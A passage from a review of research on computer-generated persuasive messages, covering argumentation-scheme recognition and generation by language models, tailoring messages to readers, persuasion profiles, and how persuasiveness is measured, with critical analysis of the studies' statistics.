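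A program that recognises schemes would be a more direct check, and Ruiz-Dolz and colleagues trained one on their corpus. It identified the right scheme out of 20 almost every time, with a score above 99 percent in English, even for topics that were not in its training data. They warn that this result applies to their corpus. Its arguments state every premise in full, often in wording close to the scheme's own, so a phrase like "in position to know" is nearly enough to identify the scheme. People usually leave premises out, as in the leaflet about Dr Marsh, which omits the premise that blood pressure is part of cardiology.

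The results are very different for ArgU's data. *ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 46 argumentation tasks, one of which was to name the scheme of an argument from ArgU's corpus. The models chose among seven labels and had a definition of each. The paper scored the models by macro-F1, which combines the share of each scheme's arguments that a model finds with how often it is right when it names that scheme, averaged over the schemes. A perfect score is 1, and random guessing would get about 0.14 at best.

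With four worked examples in the prompt, Mistral-22b, Qwen3-32b and Llama-3.3-70b scored between 0.23 and 0.26. Asking Qwen3 to think step by step lowered its score to 0.13. On reasoning tasks like this one, it did not finish its reasoning 78 percent of the time, and the researchers used a random label as its answer in those cases.

These very low scores are hard to interpret because most of the "correct" answers came from ArgU's labelling program, so even a perfect model would lose marks wherever that program was wrong. The human evaluator had also matched only about half of the better labels. None of the three models is a leading one as of late 2026. Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues (2026) report in *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making*, a short overview of the field, that larger models can classify complex schemes well from a few examples, while smaller ones remain inadequate. A fair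 test of a current model would need labels that several experts had agreed on.

*ArgBench* also includes ArgU's original task, writing an argument from facts, a stance and a scheme. Its automatic measure compares the meaning of the new argument with that of an existing one. This comparison is of little use for judging whether the argument follows the chosen scheme, since two arguments can be very similar in meaning and still follow different schemes. For example, "Doctors say that salt raises blood pressure" and "salt raises blood pressure" differ only in the appeal to a source. Ajjour and colleagues acknowledge that evaluating generated arguments reliably would need human judgement.

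Another approach is to recover the slots from the finished text. In *Translating Natural Language Arguments to Computational Arguments Using LLMs* (2024), Trajano, Engelmann and colleagues gave models an argument, its scheme and up to five worked examples, and asked for a formal version with every slot filled. Experts rated the results for 100 arguments from ten schemes. The models handled simple schemes with little help, but complex ones seemed to need more examples.

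Trajano and colleagues wanted software agents to understand what people say to them, but their method could also test whether an argument fits its scheme and catch faults that a label misses. Their paper includes a faulty argument meant to illustrate position to know. Peter is a doctor, and John asserts that smoking causes cancer, so we should conclude that it does. The scheme is easy to recognise, but the argument fails because Peter is the one who knows and John is the one who makes the claim. A program that filled in the slots would find two names where the scheme allows one.

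### Write, review, revise

In several systems since 2025, one language model writes a draft, another reviews it, and the draft goes back for revision until it passes. Vasileiou and colleagues describe these loops, along with prompts that require a model to follow legal argument schemes, as part of a wider move away from templates. The ARGUS system, which writes persuasive articles for or against a proposition, also ends with repeated refinement (*ARGUS*, 2026).

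*R-Debater* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to formal debates in Chinese, with speeches of 1,000 characters or more. The system first labels each speech in 1,000 past debates with any of seven schemes it uses, including expert opinion, analogy and negative consequences. It also grades how well the speaker used each scheme, from poor to excellent. To write a new speech, it looks up similar ones and keeps the schemes that worked well in them. The system thus chooses its own schemes, whereas ArgU and NLAS-MULTI leave the choice to the user.

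A judging agent (a language model with its own instructions) then checks whether the draft keeps to its side, is relevant and follows the schemes. If it doesn't, the judging agent explains the problem and another agent rewrites the speech. The scheme labels seem fairly reliable, since the labelling agent agreed with human experts at a kappa of 0.72. Its quality grades were less reliable, with a correlation of 0.64 to the experts' scores.

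Li and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time to see what each contributed. They used an automatic score for the speeches that combines persuasiveness, logic and use of facts. The score fell from 0.831 to 0.776 without the module that optimises drafts, and to 0.528 without the argumentation schemes, by far the largest drop.

The drop is suspiciously large, so it is weaker evidence that schemes help than it looks. Plain language models with no schemes, retrieval or review scored between 0.59 and 0.65 in the main experiment. They were larger than the model in the removal test, so the comparison is rough, but it would still be odd if a system missing only the schemes wrote worse speeches than a plain model. The system uses scheme labels to select its examples, so removing them may have broken the rest of the system. Twenty experienced debaters choosing among four speeches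 preferred the full system's 76 percent of the time, but they were judging the whole system, not the schemes alone.

*CAF-Gen* (Baba and Chudziak, 2026) shows the reviewing step in more detail, although its system does not write new arguments. It uses two agents to turn 402 persuasive essays, in which people had already marked the claims and premises, into formal arguments for Carneades, the program that treats critical questions as extra premises. One agent, the Creator, decides which scheme each argument follows and what standard of proof applies, among other things. The other, the Reviewer, goes through a checklist and either accepts the result or returns it with comments, with a limit of five attempts.

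The Reviewer accepted 34.6 percent of the essays at the first attempt and 91.3 percent by the end, after an average of 2.35 rounds. Wrong schemes accounted for 38.9 percent of the issues it raised, second only to faulty links between statements. In one essay, the Creator had labelled an argument as positive consequences. The Reviewer pointed to the words "Without following trends, such people would have a hard time" and suggested negative consequences instead, and the Creator made the change.

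The rise in acceptance shows that the Creator got better at passing the Reviewer's checks. It is less certain that the schemes were right, because both agents ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro and a shared misunderstanding would have gone unnoticed. There is no large set of correct answers to compare them with. Baba and Chudziak compared the first and last versions of ten essays themselves and thought the last version was better in every case. They also found some of the Reviewer's objections debatable or too strict.

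In a loop like this, a reviewer could check that a draft health message about salt names an expert, states the expert's field and reports what the expert said. But every round needs at least two calls to a language model, and Li and colleagues list the extra delay and computing as a limitation of their system. Adding stages can also introduce new errors. Vasileiou and colleagues cite work on preparing argumentative essays in which models did well on the separate steps but worse when they did them in sequence, because mistakes in one step carried over to the next.

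### Leaving the structure to a program

A conventional program can also apply the scheme instead of the language model. In *Towards Neurosymbolic Argumentative Agents* (2025), Panisson and Trajano store each scheme as a rule in such a program. "Role to know", for example, has four premises: a person has a certain role, people in that role know about a subject, the person asserts something, and the assertion belongs to that subject. The program fills the slots from facts it already has, such as Mary's being a doctor. It accepts the argument only if it can support every premise and answer every critical question favourably, including whether Mary is reliable.

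A fixed template then turns the rule into English: "Mary is a doctor, and doctors know about cancer." Mary's assertion that smoking causes cancer comes next, followed by the conclusion that we should believe it. The language model mainly translates what people write into the program's format, which includes inferring the premises they left unstated.

This again guarantees that the message fits the scheme, but it also brings back the limits of older systems. As with GenIE, the letter-writing program for genetic counsellors, someone has to build the store of facts, and the sentences sound formulaic because they come from templates. A language model could reword them more naturally, but it might also drop a premise or strengthen the conclusion, so the new version would need its own check.

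## How is the argument fitted to its audience?

ArguMessage has no model of the reader, so it would send the same message about what a nutritionist recommends to patients who trust doctors and patients who distrust them. Tailoring means choosing the argument, or its wording, to suit a particular person or group. Software can do this in two main ways. It can choose a type of argument based on something measured about the reader, such as personality or past behaviour, or it can use a language model to infer what the reader probably believes and values, and plan the text around that.

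Very little of this research uses argumentation schemes. Most of it tailors messages to readers using Cialdini's principles, wording that suits their personality, or their political attributes, so it is only indirect evidence about schemes.

### Matching the argument to a trait

The research on healthy eating that led to ArguMessage used the first method. In 2017 the team gave people a personality assessment, asked them to imagine themselves in a scenario, and had them judge messages based on Cialdini's principles. Authority was the most effective principle across a range of personality types. Conscientious people were more willing to be persuaded than others, and people preferred positively framed messages to negatively framed ones.

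Tailoring helps only when the best message for one reader is not the best for another, which statisticians call an interaction. None of the findings above is a reason to tailor, because if authority works best for nearly everyone, a campaign should send everyone the authority message. Alongside this general preference for authority, the team found some interactions between personality and the principles. Thomas and colleagues later found that the persuasiveness of a type of message also depends on the subject, so a match between message and reader that works for food may fail for email security.

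*Persuasive Messages* (Mayer, Thiesse and Fleisch, 2014) describes a clearer interaction, found in a 2001 experiment by Guadagno and colleagues. Reminding people of an earlier commitment made those with a strong preference for consistency more likely to comply and those with a weak preference less likely. A message built on the commitment scheme would therefore be worth sending only to the first group. *Argument Strength is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2017), which measured change in belief rather than compliance, reports that emotional arguments were more convincing to conscientious, open and agreeable people.

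Ratings of messages can also be a poor guide to what people do. In *Actual Persuasiveness*, Ciocarlan, Masthoff and Oren had 130 people play a short text adventure in which seven characters needed help. Each request reflected one of seven persuasion principles, Cialdini's original six plus unity. Players chose one character, then another from those remaining, until they had in effect ranked all seven. The reward was the same whatever they chose.

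Forty-four players began with the character who had once done them a favour (reciprocity), and 30 with the one whose company they enjoyed (liking). Only seven began with the king's request (authority), and 38 left it until last. This kind of authority is very different from the kind in the healthy-eating study, where the result looks like the opposite. The king "would really like you to help", and his wishes are not evidence of anything, whereas a nutritionist's recommendation is at least a reason to believe something about food.

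Personality made little difference in the game. Its strongest correlation with the rankings was 0.249, so no trait accounted for more than about 6 percent of the variation. Eleven of the 35 correlations were significant, when chance alone would produce about two, so there is probably some real effect. The paper also concludes that scarcity could persuade men more than women, but women chose the scarcity request earlier on average (position 3.96, against 4.73 for men), which suggests the opposite.

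Players' own earlier choices were a better guide to their preferences than the personality test. Fifty-five players returned a week later, and their two rankings of each principle had correlations between 0.35 and 0.66. If preferences are that stable, a system could skip the test and learn from people's choices.

### Persuasion profiles

A persuasion profile is a set of estimates of how well each type of message works on one person. Kaptein and van Halteren (2012), in *Adaptive persuasive messaging to increase service retention*, built a system that updates these estimates after every message. The difficulty is that a new user has no history, and a few responses are not much to go on. Their solution is to start from how other people respond:

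estimate = (k + Mμ) / (n + M)

Here μ is the expected success rate at the start, n is the number of times this user has received that type of message, and k is how often it worked. M is the number of observations the starting estimate counts for. Suppose authority messages work 70 percent of the time in general and M is 10. If a user has received ten and acted on three, the estimate is (3 + 7) / 20, or 50 percent. If the user keeps responding at the same rate, the estimate after 90 messages is (27 + 7) / 100, or 34 percent, and the general success rate has little effect on it.

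For each type of message, the system draws a random value from the range that the evidence still allows, then sends the type with the highest draw. Types with little evidence have a wide range, so they sometimes get the highest draw and are tried again. If the system always sent the message with the highest estimate, one unlucky response could permanently rule out a good message.

The researchers tested this on 1,129 users of a commercial exercise service. Users wore an activity monitor and had to connect it to a computer to upload their data. Those who had not done so for three days got an email reminder. Some reminders had an extra paragraph based on authority, scarcity or social proof. One of the authority paragraphs began "Experienced coaches recommend frequent uploads of your activity data", which is close to ArguMessage's version of expert opinion. The researchers counted a reminder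 as successful if the user connected the monitor within 24 hours of opening the email.

| Group | Reminder | Success | Users who dropped out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Standard text only | 28.5% | 25.1% |
| Best in pretest | Always authority | 24.2% | 26.0% |
| Random | Any type, chosen at random | 25.6% | 20.8% |
| Adaptive | Chosen from the user's profile | 26.3% | 18.9% |

The plain reminder had the highest success rate, although the overall differences between the groups were not significant. The case for adaptation depends on how quickly reminders became less effective as users received more of them. This decline was significantly slower in the adaptive group than in the control and authority groups, but not significantly slower than in the random group. Users in both the random and adaptive groups got a variety of messages, so variety may explain much of the benefit.

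The system also had little chance to learn, because users received only about nine reminders each, or two or three of each of the four types. A daily message over several months would be a fairer test. The authority paragraph had the worst success rate, although the 80 people in the pretest had rated it the most motivating.

A trial on snacking gave a similar result. *Adaptive persuasive systems* (2012) describes the original experiment, which used a questionnaire to measure each person's susceptibility to different persuasion principles and then sent text messages to discourage snacking. Its analysis concluded that matched messages worked better than randomly selected ones. Mayer and colleagues reanalysed the data with stricter inclusion rules, which left 55 people who had kept a food diary for two weeks and received a daily message in the second week.

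People whose messages matched their profile ate 0.44 fewer unhealthy snacks a day than before, and those who got random messages ate 0.67 fewer. People who got the principle that suited them least ate slightly more, but the increase was not significant. Mayer and colleagues suggest that even a well-chosen principle becomes boring when people receive it every day.

They also conclude that random and matched messages are equally effective, but the data don't establish this. The groups had between 16 and 21 people, and the confidence interval for the difference is wide. Compared with random messages, matched messages could have prevented anywhere from 0.68 fewer snacks a day to 0.22 more, and either would be a large difference for people who ate about one a day. The evidence that a bad match does harm is stronger than the evidence that a good match helps. Knowing that a bad match does harm would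 still be useful to a campaign that can send only one message, since it can't rely on variety instead.

### ARGUS and the imagined reader

In the ARGUS system, a language model writes a description of someone who holds the opposing view, and the system plans an article to change that person's mind. It doesn't measure anything about the actual reader. One example in *ARGUS* is an article supporting the statement "Autonomous cars have safety algorithms".

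1. **Input Analyzer.** This module decides whether the topic needs a web search and, if so, runs one. It then extracts the main claims and some background. If the input is a full argument, it also lists the premises, unstated assumptions and gaps.
2. **Theory-of-Mind Reasoner.** Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others think and feel. The module lists emotional themes that affect the audience, up to five positions they hold with the reason for each, their values, and ways to reconcile those values with the article's position. For the cars, it predicts that readers will dismiss "safety algorithm" as a marketing phrase.
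3. **Argument Planner.** The planner divides the article into two to four subtopics. Each has its key points, a likely objection and a main mode of persuasion, along with a search for evidence if it needs one. The plan for the cars begins by defining "safety algorithm", because that is what the imagined reader objects to. Evidence from real systems comes next, then their failures, then oversight.
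4. **Argument Writer.** The writer turns the plan into continuous prose. The finished article defines a safety algorithm as software that detects danger and reduces harm, and gives automatic emergency braking as an example.
5. **Iterative Refiner.** A language model scores the draft on qualities such as persuasiveness, accuracy and fit with the audience's values. If the score is too low, the system revises the weakest parts, up to twice, and keeps the best version.

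The planner's modes of persuasion are logos (reasoning), pathos (emotion), ethos (credibility) and evidence. The first three come from classical rhetoric and are much broader than Walton's schemes. Ethos, for example, includes both expert authority and shared values, so an argument from expert opinion and an appeal to what a community believes could both be labelled ethos. Like Cialdini's principles, the label does not specify premises. A planner could instead assign schemes and choose them to answer expected objections, but the ARGUS experiments did not test this.

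The imagined reader is also often generic. For a short statement such as "Hate speech is free speech", the system's only information about the reader is that they agree with it. The resulting profile includes fear of government censorship and distrust of central authority, which probably fits many supporters but not all. The system has more information about the reader when the input is a post from Change My View, a Reddit forum where people explain an opinion and invite others to challenge it.

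### How well ARGUS did

GPT-5.4 judged ARGUS against four simpler methods, including a single prompt and a version that wrote a plan first. ARGUS ranked first in all nine combinations of three topic sets and three underlying language models, and won between 58 and 89 percent of its comparisons.

The judge also played a sceptical reader and rated each article from 1 (no change of mind) to 10 (fully persuaded). ARGUS averaged 7.88 with DeepSeek-V3.2, 6.52 with Qwen3.5-Flash and 7.75 with GPT-5-mini. A single prompt to the same models scored 7.41, 5.74 and 7.35. ARGUS scored higher with all three models, but by less than half a point with two of them.

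Tailoring a message to its reader may add little to its persuasiveness. When modules were removed one at a time, performance fell most without the refiner, then without the planner, and then without the Theory-of-Mind Reasoner. Revising the draft seems to have helped more than describing the reader.

On the Reddit posts, articles that relied more on emotional appeals (pathos) got lower persuasion scores, with a correlation of −0.31. Emotional appeals may work badly on that forum, or the emotional articles may have had the hardest readers to persuade, because the planner is designed to use more pathos on audiences it expects to resist.

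In the human comparison, three computer and data science students each ranked five articles for each of 30 propositions, one from ARGUS and one from each of four simpler methods. GPT-5-mini wrote all the articles, and the students did not know which method had produced each one. ARGUS had the best average rank and the most first places.

The students often ranked the articles differently. Their agreement, measured by Kendall's tau, was 0.242, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. If there were no ties, two students would put a given pair of articles in the same order about 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. They were also instructed to consider structure and rhetorical devices such as concrete examples and figures, which ARGUS is designed to provide.

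More importantly, this comparison did not test tailoring. ARGUS generated articles for people who disagreed with its position, but the students ranked articles whether or not they disagreed with them. A student who already agreed with an article may have found it persuasive for that reason, as the paper acknowledges. Nobody measured whether the students changed their minds.

### What simulated readers can show

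A simulated sceptic has some advantages over a human one. Its starting position is fixed, so it can't have agreed with the argument all along. It can also compare thousands of drafts under the same conditions. This makes it useful for finding drafts that ignore an obvious objection.

A test against a simulated opponent cannot show that a real sceptic would change their mind. One language model guesses what opponents think, and another plays an opponent. If both have the same stereotype, an article that answers it will score well even if actual opponents have other concerns. ARGUS's judge was a different model from the ones that wrote the articles, but models trained on similar text may still make similar mistakes. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) cites work in which none of nine earlier models accurately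 reproduced the political opinions of 22 American demographic groups.

The simulated scores are also much too high to be taken as a measure of real persuasion. The average is above 7 on a scale that ends at complete persuasion, which suggests that the simulated reader has mostly changed sides. In Hackenburg and Margetts's own experiment with human readers, messages from GPT-4 moved opinion by about five percentage points. The simulation may still rank methods correctly, but *ARGUS* leaves comparing its results with human attitude change to future work.

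### Does tailoring make language models more persuasive?

Several experiments have tested tailored messages on people. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) ran seven studies with 1,788 participants in total and concluded that personalised messages from ChatGPT had significantly more influence than other messages. The prompts were very simple. For introverts, the researchers asked GPT-3 to "Write an iPhone ad for someone who is reserved and quiet".

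In the first two studies, participants saw pairs of advertisements written for opposite ends of a personality trait and judged which was more effective. The table gives the link between the trait and the preference as a standardised coefficient. A value of 0.40 means that people one standard deviation higher in the trait leaned 0.40 standard deviations further towards the matching advertisement.

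| Trait | First study (120 people) | Second study (471 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Extraversion | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Agreeableness | −0.17 (not significant) | 0.00 (not significant) |

The effects were smaller in the larger study, though three of the four were significant in both. Telling people that an AI had written the advertisements to suit particular personalities made no significant difference. This matters for proposals to label such messages, although findings from iPhone advertisements may not apply to politics.

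These two studies show that extraverts favoured the advertisement for extraverts more than introverts did. Neither study included a neutral advertisement, so both groups might still have preferred one that simply described the phone.

*The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* found a similar pattern with ten real political advertisements from Facebook in Britain. A language model scored how well each would appeal to people high in openness. Readers whose openness was closer to that score rated the advertisement as more persuasive, in both a group of 440 and a second group of 804. Like the iPhone studies, this study measured perceived persuasiveness and did not test whether anyone changed their mind.

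Hackenburg and Margetts measured attitude change. Participants answered questions about their politics and background, and GPT-4 wrote each of them a message of about 200 words on one of four issues. One group received messages that used their real attributes, and another received messages that used incorrect ones. A third group received the most persuasive message GPT-4 could write without personal information. The figures are percentage-point changes compared with a control group.

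| Issue | Correctly targeted | Generic | Wrongly targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.02 | 6.37 | 8.03 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.29 | 11.94 | 4.21 |
| Support for NATO | 5.62 | 8.37 | 0.96 |
| Renewable energy | 0.41 | 1.07 | 0.14 |
| All four | 4.83 | 6.20 | 3.12 |

Overall, correctly targeted messages did not differ significantly from generic ones, though they did significantly worse on China and NATO. Each extra attribute used for targeting, up to a total of nine, added an estimated 0.13 points, which was not significantly different from zero.

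Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found in two further studies of controversial American issues that neither customised nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic message.

The most favourable result for tailoring in conversation comes from a 2025 study of live debates by Salvi and colleagues. According to *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a survey of the field by Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, GPT-4 was about as persuasive as a human opponent, and significantly more persuasive than humans when it had a little personal information about the other person. Both results compare GPT-4 with humans, and one version can beat humans significantly while the other does not, even if the difference between the two versions is small or uncertain.

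### Why the results conflict

Much of the disagreement comes from what each study compared tailored messages with. On NATO, correctly targeted messages moved opinion nearly six times as far as wrongly targeted ones, a significant difference, but the generic message did better than both. Without the generic message, the study would have found a large benefit from tailoring. Similarly, in the snacking trial, matched messages did far better than mismatched ones but no better than a random mix. Comparing tailored messages with badly matched ones therefore mostly shows that a bad match does harm.

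Other comparisons tailor an argument and rewrite it at the same time. Noels and colleagues describe a study in which language models rewrote ineffective arguments to appeal to liberals or conservatives, and people rated the new versions as more effective. Rewriting a weak argument may improve it for everyone, so isolating the effect of tailoring would require a comparison with untailored rewrites.

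The two studies also gave the model different information about readers. Matz and colleagues gave it a personality trait that describes how people like to be addressed, while Hackenburg and Margetts gave it political and demographic attributes. Knowing that someone is a 50-year-old Democrat reveals little about that person's opinion of NATO. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that GPT-4 may have relied on stereotypes instead, which could put readers off. Health campaigns often use more relevant information. Mayer and colleagues cite a review of 57 health interventions in which tailored messages generally did better, especially when they accounted for factors such as a person's attitudes and confidence in their ability to change.

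A profile of the reader adds less in a conversation than in a single message. The writer of a single message has to guess the reader's objections, but in a conversation the reader states them, and a competent language model will respond to them even if its prompt contains no personal data. The "generic" version of a chatbot is therefore already tailored to some extent.

The studies also measured different things. *How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion* (2026) explains that tailoring is expected to help by making messages feel more relevant and making readers think of themselves. Tailoring can do both, and raise an advertisement's rating, without changing opinions on an issue such as sanctions.

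In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agree that their result does not rule out personalised persuasion. They tested one model and one way of prompting it, and think that later systems might do better. A current model would probably make better guesses about a reader than GPT-4 did, but it would probably also write a better generic message, which tailoring has to improve on to be worthwhile.

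For now, the evidence favours writing one good message over targeting people by demographic group. Tailoring messages to what someone has said or done is more promising, but in these experiments it has not yet clearly outperformed a strong generic message or a varied set of messages.

### The personal data each method needs

The methods differ greatly in how much they have to know about a reader.

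| Method | Information about the reader | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Matching to personality | Scores on one or more traits | A questionnaire, or predictions from online behaviour |
| Persuasion profile | An identifier, the messages received and the responses | The person's use of the service |
| Political targeting | Up to nine attributes in Hackenburg and Margetts's experiment | The person's own answers, or an existing database |
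| ARGUS | The opposing view, or a text that explains it | The topic, or a public post |

Personality questionnaires can be short. Ciocarlan and colleagues used one with ten items, and Matz and colleagues used one with 30. A company may not need a questionnaire, since Matz and colleagues cite research that predicts personality from Facebook likes, social media posts, card spending and smartphone sensors. These predictions contain errors, and the trials above suggest that a message matched to the wrong personality can be worse than an untailored one.

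ARGUS needs no data about an individual, so it is the easiest method to use on strangers. If someone has posted a long explanation of their views, that post contains most of what ARGUS can use.

A persuasion profile doesn't need a name or demographic details. In the exercise trial, the messaging system stored only a scrambled identifier and a record of reminders and uploads, and the researchers did not know users' ages or genders. The system used an invisible image in each email to detect when it was opened. The profile can still be sensitive because it records which kinds of appeal work on a person, and the same kinds of appeal can be used for almost any request. Kaptein and van Halteren note that one profile could work across many applications. A company could therefore use what it learned from exercise reminders to sell the same person something else, and so could anyone it shared the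 profile with.

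## How is persuasiveness tested, and does the scheme matter?

Researchers test persuasive messages in four main ways. They ask readers how persuasive a message is, have a language model score it, measure whether readers' views change, or record what readers do afterwards. Ratings and model scores are easy to collect, but they are weak evidence that a message will change readers' views or behaviour. Measured changes in views or behaviour are much stronger evidence, if the study has a control group. The one direct comparison of argumentation schemes used ratings.

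### Ratings by readers

Perceived persuasiveness is how persuasive people say a message is. Thomas and colleagues give three reasons why researchers often measure this instead of real change. First, measuring real change takes effort. A study of healthy eating, for example, may need food diaries, which are tedious and often unreliable. Second, other influences can hide the effect of a message, as bad weather might in a campaign for greener travel. Third, a control group can be unethical if it means withholding messages that would help some pupils to study.

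The usual defence of ratings is that they correlate with actual effectiveness. *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages* combined 40 results and found a correlation of 0.41 between ratings and attitudes, after correcting for measurement error. Daniel O'Keefe, a communication scholar, argues that this is the wrong kind of evidence for a campaign, which needs to know which of its messages works better. The correlation shows instead that people who rate a message highly tend to have more favourable attitudes.

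An invented example shows the difference. Six people each read one of two messages about vegetables, rate it from 1 to 7, and later report how many extra portions they ate that week.

| | Ratings | Extra portions |
|---|---|---|
| Three readers of message A | 4, 5, 6 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Three readers of message B | 3, 4, 5 | 2, 3, 4 |

Across all six readers, ratings and portions correlate at 0.45, close to the published figure. But message A has the higher average rating (5 against 4), while readers of message B ate more (3 extra portions against 2). A campaign that relied on the ratings would send message A, the less effective one.

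O'Keefe suggests that ratings may reflect the reader more than the message. A smoker who has already set a date to quit will probably find an anti-smoking advertisement convincing and is also more likely to quit, even if the advertisement has no effect.

In a 2018 review of 151 pairs of messages, O'Keefe found that the higher-rated message was also the more effective one in 58 percent of cases, which was not significantly better than chance. Other researchers wrote replies defending ratings. A rough calculation that treats the pairs as independent puts the true rate between 50 and 66 percent, so ratings may help a little, but picking the higher-rated message would still be wrong at least a third of the time. Among the exercise reminders in the previous section, for example, the authority message had the best ratings in the pretest but the lowest success rate.

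### Scores from language models

Model judges, such as the one that scored the ARGUS articles, are quick, but their scores depend heavily on their instructions. In *MA²P* (2026), the judge classifies a conversation as successful persuasion if the listener agrees, shows clear interest or wants to learn more. Someone who asks for more information about a diet would therefore count as persuaded without having agreed to follow it.

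The top score on the five-point scale in *LLM Can be a Dangerous Persuader* (2025) is for "highly compelling, personalized arguments" that transform the other person's perspective. A judge using this scale will favour personalised messages by definition, so its scores can't show whether personalisation works.

*Can Language Models Recognize Convincing Arguments?* (2024) compared models with people as judges of arguments, using a collection of debates that included people's votes and personal traits. The models matched humans at telling strong arguments from weak ones, predicting people's positions from their beliefs and demographics, and judging how an argument would appeal to a particular person. The combined predictions of several models were better than those of humans.

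This is encouraging, and current models are much more capable than those of 2024. But a vote for the more convincing side is closer to a rating than to a measured change of mind. If people's ratings are a poor guide to which message works, a model that predicts those ratings perfectly will be just as poor. A model judge therefore needs checking against attitude change, and one such check appears below.

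### Attitude change and behaviour

To measure attitude change, researchers randomly assign some people to receive a message and others to a control group that does not. Everyone then states their views on the same scale:

effect = average final attitude with the message − average final attitude without it

Random assignment makes the groups similar at the start, apart from chance differences. The control group is necessary because people's answers can change for reasons other than the message, such as news events or considering the same question twice.

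People can also change their views without changing their behaviour. Someone may come to approve of vegetables and still not eat any. This may matter less when the aim is to choose between messages. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* draws on 317 studies of 22 ways to vary a message. The relative effectiveness of messages was very similar whether the studies measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour. The message that changes attitudes more will therefore probably also change behaviour more, though the change in behaviour may be much smaller than the change in attitude.

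Asking people for their views on the subject before and after they see a message is a better way to choose one than asking what they think of the message. Both tests can use a questionnaire, so the better one need not be much harder to run.

### The direct comparison of schemes

Thomas and colleagues compared five of ArguMessage's schemes in 2019, as part of a project to build a better rating scale. They collected 60 questions from 15 earlier papers, few of which reported whether the questions had been tested, and cut the list to 30. Ninety-two people then used these questions to rate healthy-eating messages from 1 to 7, which produced 249 ratings. The researchers grouped questions that people tended to answer alike and dropped any question that belonged to several groups or fitted poorly, which left nine questions in three groups.

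| Part of the scale | What the three statements say |
|---|---|
| Effectiveness | The message will change my behaviour; it causes me to make some changes; I will change my attitude |
| Quality | The message is accurate; it is trustworthy; I believe it is true |
| Capability | The message has the potential to change users' behaviour, to influence it, and to inspire users |

Overall perceived persuasiveness is the average of effectiveness, quality and capability. Only effectiveness measures the reader's own response. Quality measures credibility, and capability is about "users" in general, so people can rate a message highly because they think it would work on somebody else.

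Another 134 people used the nine statements to rate email security messages, giving 573 ratings. The same three groups of statements fitted these answers well, so the scale seems to work for more than one subject. Thomas and colleagues had not yet tested whether people would give the same ratings a few days later.

The table shows the average scores. The midpoint of the scale is 4.

| Scheme | Eating, overall | Eating, effectiveness | Email, overall | Email, effectiveness |
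|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment with goal | 4.68 | 3.93 | 3.84 | 3.51 |
| Expert opinion with goal | 4.63 | 3.56 | 5.00 | 4.40 |
| Practical reasoning with goal | 4.32 | 3.74 | 4.08 | 3.59 |
| Sunk cost with action | 4.21 | 3.76 | 3.94 | 3.61 |
| Position to know with goal | 3.63 | 2.71 | 4.41 | 4.06 |

Commitment did about as well as expert opinion for healthy eating but much worse for email security. For eating, commitment ranked first, but its lead over expert opinion was only 0.05 and not significant. The only significant overall differences were that position to know scored below both of those schemes. For email, commitment ranked last. Expert opinion scored significantly higher than all the other schemes, and position to know scored significantly higher than commitment.

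Much of expert opinion's success comes from the quality statements, where it scored highest for both subjects (5.45 for eating and 5.52 for email). It came fourth out of five on effectiveness for eating, and none of the eating messages reached the midpoint on that measure. Readers apparently believed the nutritionist who recommended a daily calorie log but did not expect to start keeping one.

The two authority schemes, expert opinion and position to know, differed by a full point for eating. Differences like this may help explain why studies of Cialdini's principles disagree. Thomas and colleagues list several, including one by Orji and colleagues in which commitment and reciprocity worked best, another in which scarcity did, and their own earlier study, in which authority did. The studies covered different subjects and used different measures, and their "authority" messages may have followed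 different schemes.

### One message is not a scheme

The main weakness of the comparison is that each scheme had only one message per subject. Any message's score depends partly on its scheme and partly on everything else about it, such as its wording, its length and the advice it gives. If s is the effect of the scheme and m is the effect of everything else, the difference between two messages is:

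difference = (s₁ − s₂) + (m₁ − m₂)

With only one message per scheme, a study can measure only the combined effect of the scheme and the wording. Recruiting more readers would make that measurement more precise, but it would not separate the two effects.

The messages differ greatly in ways other than their scheme. The email message for commitment has 47 words, repeats itself and contains a grammatical mistake, while the one for expert opinion has 23 words and no such mistake. The eating message cites "a nutritionist", but the email message cites "a renowned email security expert", and the word "renowned" alone might raise its score. The advice also differs, since avoiding suspicious attachments is much easier than recording every calorie.

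The position-to-know scheme scored 0.78 points higher for email than for eating. Thomas and colleagues suggest that people may trust experience more on computer security than on food. A simpler explanation is that the source for eating was a college football star, while the source for email was a colleague who had attended security training.

A rough check of the ten overall scores shows no sign of a scheme effect that holds for both subjects, though ten messages are far too few to rule out a real effect. After removing the tiny average difference between the two subjects, about half of the remaining variation is between schemes and half is between the two messages that share a scheme. With five schemes and two messages each, random differences between messages would also produce an even split on average.

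A better experiment would use many messages for each scheme. Suppose differences in wording give the scores of messages with the same scheme a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The difference between two single messages would then have a standard deviation of about 0.7 from wording alone, which is large compared with most of the gaps in the table. With 20 messages per scheme, the standard deviation of the difference between two scheme averages would be about 0.16. Thomas and colleagues call for a repeat with more messages and more subjects.

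The messages would also have to give the same advice, so that only the argument changed. This is hard to do, and *The Argumentative Structure Of Some Persuasive Appeal Variations* (2010) complains that researchers who compare versions of a message pay too little attention to what they are varying. *Persuasion Index* (2026) offers a program that describes a text on 15 rhetorical dimensions, which researchers could use to check that two sets of messages differ only as intended. The paper also analyzed several datasets and found some regular links between these dimensions and persuasion, but also variation by topic and by the side argued.

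### Eight strategies in conversation

Much larger experiments have compared broader strategies. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three studies involving 76,977 adults in Britain. Language models tried to persuade them on 707 political issues, usually in a conversation of up to ten turns. Participants rated their views from 0 to 100 before and afterwards, and the researchers compared the final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

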